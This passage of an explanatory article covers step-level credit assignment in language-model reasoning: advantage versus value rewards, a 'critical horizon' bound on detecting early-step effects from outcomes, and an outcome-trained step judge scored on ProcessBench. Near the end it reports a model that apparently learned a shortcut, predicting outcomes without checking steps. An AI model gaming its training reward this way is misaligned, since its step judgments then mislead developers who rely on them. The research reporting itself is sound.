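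If the situation for a language model is the entire text so far, the last situation contains almost the whole trace, so C becomes as large as the ratio for whole traces. In the example with 40 choices, C would rise from 2 to about 1.1 trillion. The polynomial guarantee is then useful only if the analyst can treat many different texts as the same situation.

### Rewarding gains in expected success

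A developer who can run rollouts doesn't have to infer step rewards from totals. They can reward each step with its value or with its *advantage*, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. Both measures depend on the reference solver that completes the rollouts.

The five-step trace from the previous section has values of 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.60 and 1.00. If the chance of success before step 1 was also 0.70, the advantages are 0, −0.50, −0.10, +0.50 and +0.40. They add up to 0.30, which is the final value minus the starting value. In general, a new solver's average total advantage equals its average true reward minus the reference solver's. The reference solver's average is a constant, so the solver with the highest average total advantage also has the highest average true reward.

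Raw values can favour the wrong solver. In a two-step example from Jia and colleagues, a solver first chooses route 1 or route 2, which earns no reward, and then makes a good or bad choice that determines the reward. The reference solver takes route 1 and would make the bad choice on either route.

| Route and choice | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, good choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
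| Route 1, bad choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route 2, good choice | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Route 2, bad choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A solver trained on values takes route 2 and earns 2/3 instead of 1. The values credit the first step of route 2 with the 1/2 that the reference solver would later earn there, then credit the final choice for the reward again. Advantages avoid this double counting. The example proves that raw values can mislead, but not that they usually do.

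An advantage is a safe reward for improving a solver, but it doesn't measure validity. In the five-step trace, step 2 is valid but awkward and has an advantage of −0.50, while step 3 is invalid and has an advantage of only −0.10.

Advantages are also noisy, because each is the difference between two estimates. With eight rollouts before a step and eight after it, and success rates near 50%, the standard error is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 200 rollouts at each point.

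### How the effect of an early step fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a much less optimistic conclusion about whether an analyst can tell from final pass-or-fail results that a particular step was good or bad.

Imagine many traces with a good version of the step and many with a bad version. Immediately after the step, the two groups differ by an amount Δ², the *signal strength*. (The measure is the chi-square divergence, an average of squared relative differences in probability.) Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, because good and bad work can lead to the same situations. After k more steps, at most η^k × Δ² remains, and the number of outcomes needed to detect it is at least roughly

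1 / (η^k × Δ²).

Solving for k gives the *critical horizon*, the farthest distance from the end at which n outcomes could reveal the difference:

k = log(nΔ²) / log(1/η).

Emadi illustrates the formula with a 50-stage semiconductor process. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers, the horizon is about 47 steps. Raising η to 0.90 would extend it to 72. With η back at 0.85, doubling the number of wafers adds only about four steps, and judging a step 100 steps from the end would require at least 57 million outcomes.

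A simple model shows what a retention factor of 0.85 could mean for reasoning. Suppose the work so far is either sound or flawed, and each step has a 3.9% chance of switching it from one to the other, through a new error or a repair. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.039)² ≈ 0.85. Work that is sound 47 steps before the end has a 51.1% chance of finishing sound, compared with 48.9% for work that is flawed at that point.

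The speed of fading depends on what later steps do. If each step had a 5% chance of introducing an error and no step ever repaired one, sound work would still be sound after 47 steps 9% of the time, while flawed work would never become sound. That difference is much easier to detect. The 47-step horizon is not an estimate for language models, because the value of 0.85 comes from a manufacturing example and Emadi tested the predicted fading on synthetic chains with η set in advance.

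Emadi also uses the theory to explain why value models trained on outcomes sometimes make nearly the same prediction for every early step. If outcomes contain almost no information about those steps, a nearly constant prediction is the best they can make. A poor training method could produce the same pattern, so it alone doesn't confirm the explanation.

### Why more rollouts help little

Extra rollouts reduce noise, but they don't enlarge an effect that has shrunk over later steps. In the model with a 3.9% chance of switching, the success rates for the two versions of the step differ by 2.2 percentage points after 47 steps. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 4,200 rollouts from each version, and that number doubles for roughly every four steps farther from the end.

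Correlation can make rollouts even less useful, as it does repeated scores of one answer. If the results of any two rollouts from the same starting point have a correlation of 0.2, 500 rollouts are about as informative as five independent ones, and running more can't raise that above five. In the semiconductor example, five independent results for each of the 10,000 starting points would extend the horizon from 47 steps to 57. In a test on grade-school maths problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49 between language model rollouts, so no number of them could be more informative than about two independent ones.

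This limit applies when the analyst is studying a type of step across many starting points. It disappears when the target is the value of one step in one trace, just as differences in difficulty stop mattering when the target is a fixed set of problems. More separately sampled rollouts then keep improving the estimate's precision, although the difference may still be too small to detect with a reasonable number of them.

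Checking the work partway through is more effective because the effect then has to remain detectable only until the next check. With a horizon of 47 steps, a 100-step trace needs at least two intermediate checks, and spacing them evenly leaves no gap longer than 34 steps. Emadi proves that even spacing gives the best worst case when every step has the same η. If the difference fades faster at some steps, checks should be closer together there.

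### How both results can be true

Jia and colleagues assume coverage is good enough to keep C manageable. Emadi argues that C grows exponentially with length in deep reasoning, so the equivalence theorem is not useful for such problems. Both positions are consistent with the example of 40 choices, where C is small only if the analyst can recognize the same situation in different traces.

Jia and colleagues define success as the sum of step rewards, while Emadi emphasizes tasks in which one wrong step ruins the result. Suppose a trace has two steps, each right or wrong, and passes only if both are right. The four possible traces then score 0, 0, 0 and 1. A regression that adds step rewards fits these scores with a baseline of −0.25 plus 0.5 for each correct step. It therefore predicts 0.25 for a trace with one correct step, although such a trace always fails.

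An analyst can make this task fit the additive model by recording earlier errors in the situation and giving the whole reward at the last step. The totals are then exactly right, but every earlier step has a reward of 0, whether it was valid or not. This model can help a developer train a better solver, but it doesn't show which step caused a failure.

The targets differ for the same reason. Jia and colleagues estimate a solver's average total, and Emadi tries to identify the fault of one step. When a step's effect on success has faded to 2.2 percentage points, misjudging it lowers a developer's success rate by at most 2.2 points on that decision. That limit doesn't help an auditor who needs to find the faulty step.

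Finally, Emadi's lower bound applies to tests that use only final results, but the traces are also visible. Suppose many solutions pass through the same intermediate equations. An analyst could estimate how often each equation leads to the next and which final equations pass, then combine these estimates to calculate the effect of an early step. This could take far fewer traces than measuring the effect from final results alone. But it requires the same equations to recur, so it again depends on coverage.

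### Step judgments from outcome-only training

A language model that already has some mathematical ability can supply information that outcome labels lack. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train a step judge without step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It receives a reward only if that prediction matches the outcome label. The model writes several assessments of each solution, and training makes those with correct predictions more likely, including their step marks.

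The trained judge was good at finding first errors on ProcessBench:

| Judge | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after training | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| Earlier outcome-only method, similar 4B model | 197,000 outcome labels | 45.3 |
| 7B maths model | human step labels | 56.5 |
| 72B process reward model | rollouts and an AI judge | 78.3 |
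| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | none for this task | 87.9 |

The rows use different underlying models, so they don't show that outcome labels are better than human step labels. The untrained 4B model already scored higher than the model trained on human labels. The first two rows provide cleaner evidence because they use the same model, and outcome labels alone raised its score by almost 25 points. Results from choosing the best of eight solutions improved much less, from 72.8% to 73.3%.

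Fan and colleagues explain the improvement with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about the true step labels:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L.

All terms are in bits. U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and L is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew the step labels. If U is 1 bit, L is 0.1 bits and 10% of predictions are wrong, then E is about 0.47 bits and the reasoning contains at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

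This bound can't guarantee that the model finds the error. A pass-or-fail outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the bound cannot exceed 1 bit, and the model could meet it by knowing only whether a solution contains an error. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution can require up to 3.5 bits. The model's ability to locate errors must therefore come largely from what it knew before training and from how it reasons.

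The bound helps predict when the method will fail. A model that can guess the outcome without checking the steps may not learn to check them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut. A version of the same model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both tasks and then levelled off.

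Written reasoning also seems necessary. When Fan and colleagues asked another 4B model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for labels without reasoning, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points when it reasoned first.

The method also requires the outcome to depend largely on whether the steps are valid. In mathematics, right answers with wrong reasoning weaken this connection. If the outcome label depends only on the final number, a judge who finds both errors in answer B and fails it earns no reward. The connection is weaker still for AI agents that search for information or use software, because they can fail by leaving out a necessary action even when no recorded step is clearly wrong. On a test of such agents, training raised three models' average accuracy at locating the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and one model became 3.2 points less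 accurate on one of the four sets of tasks.
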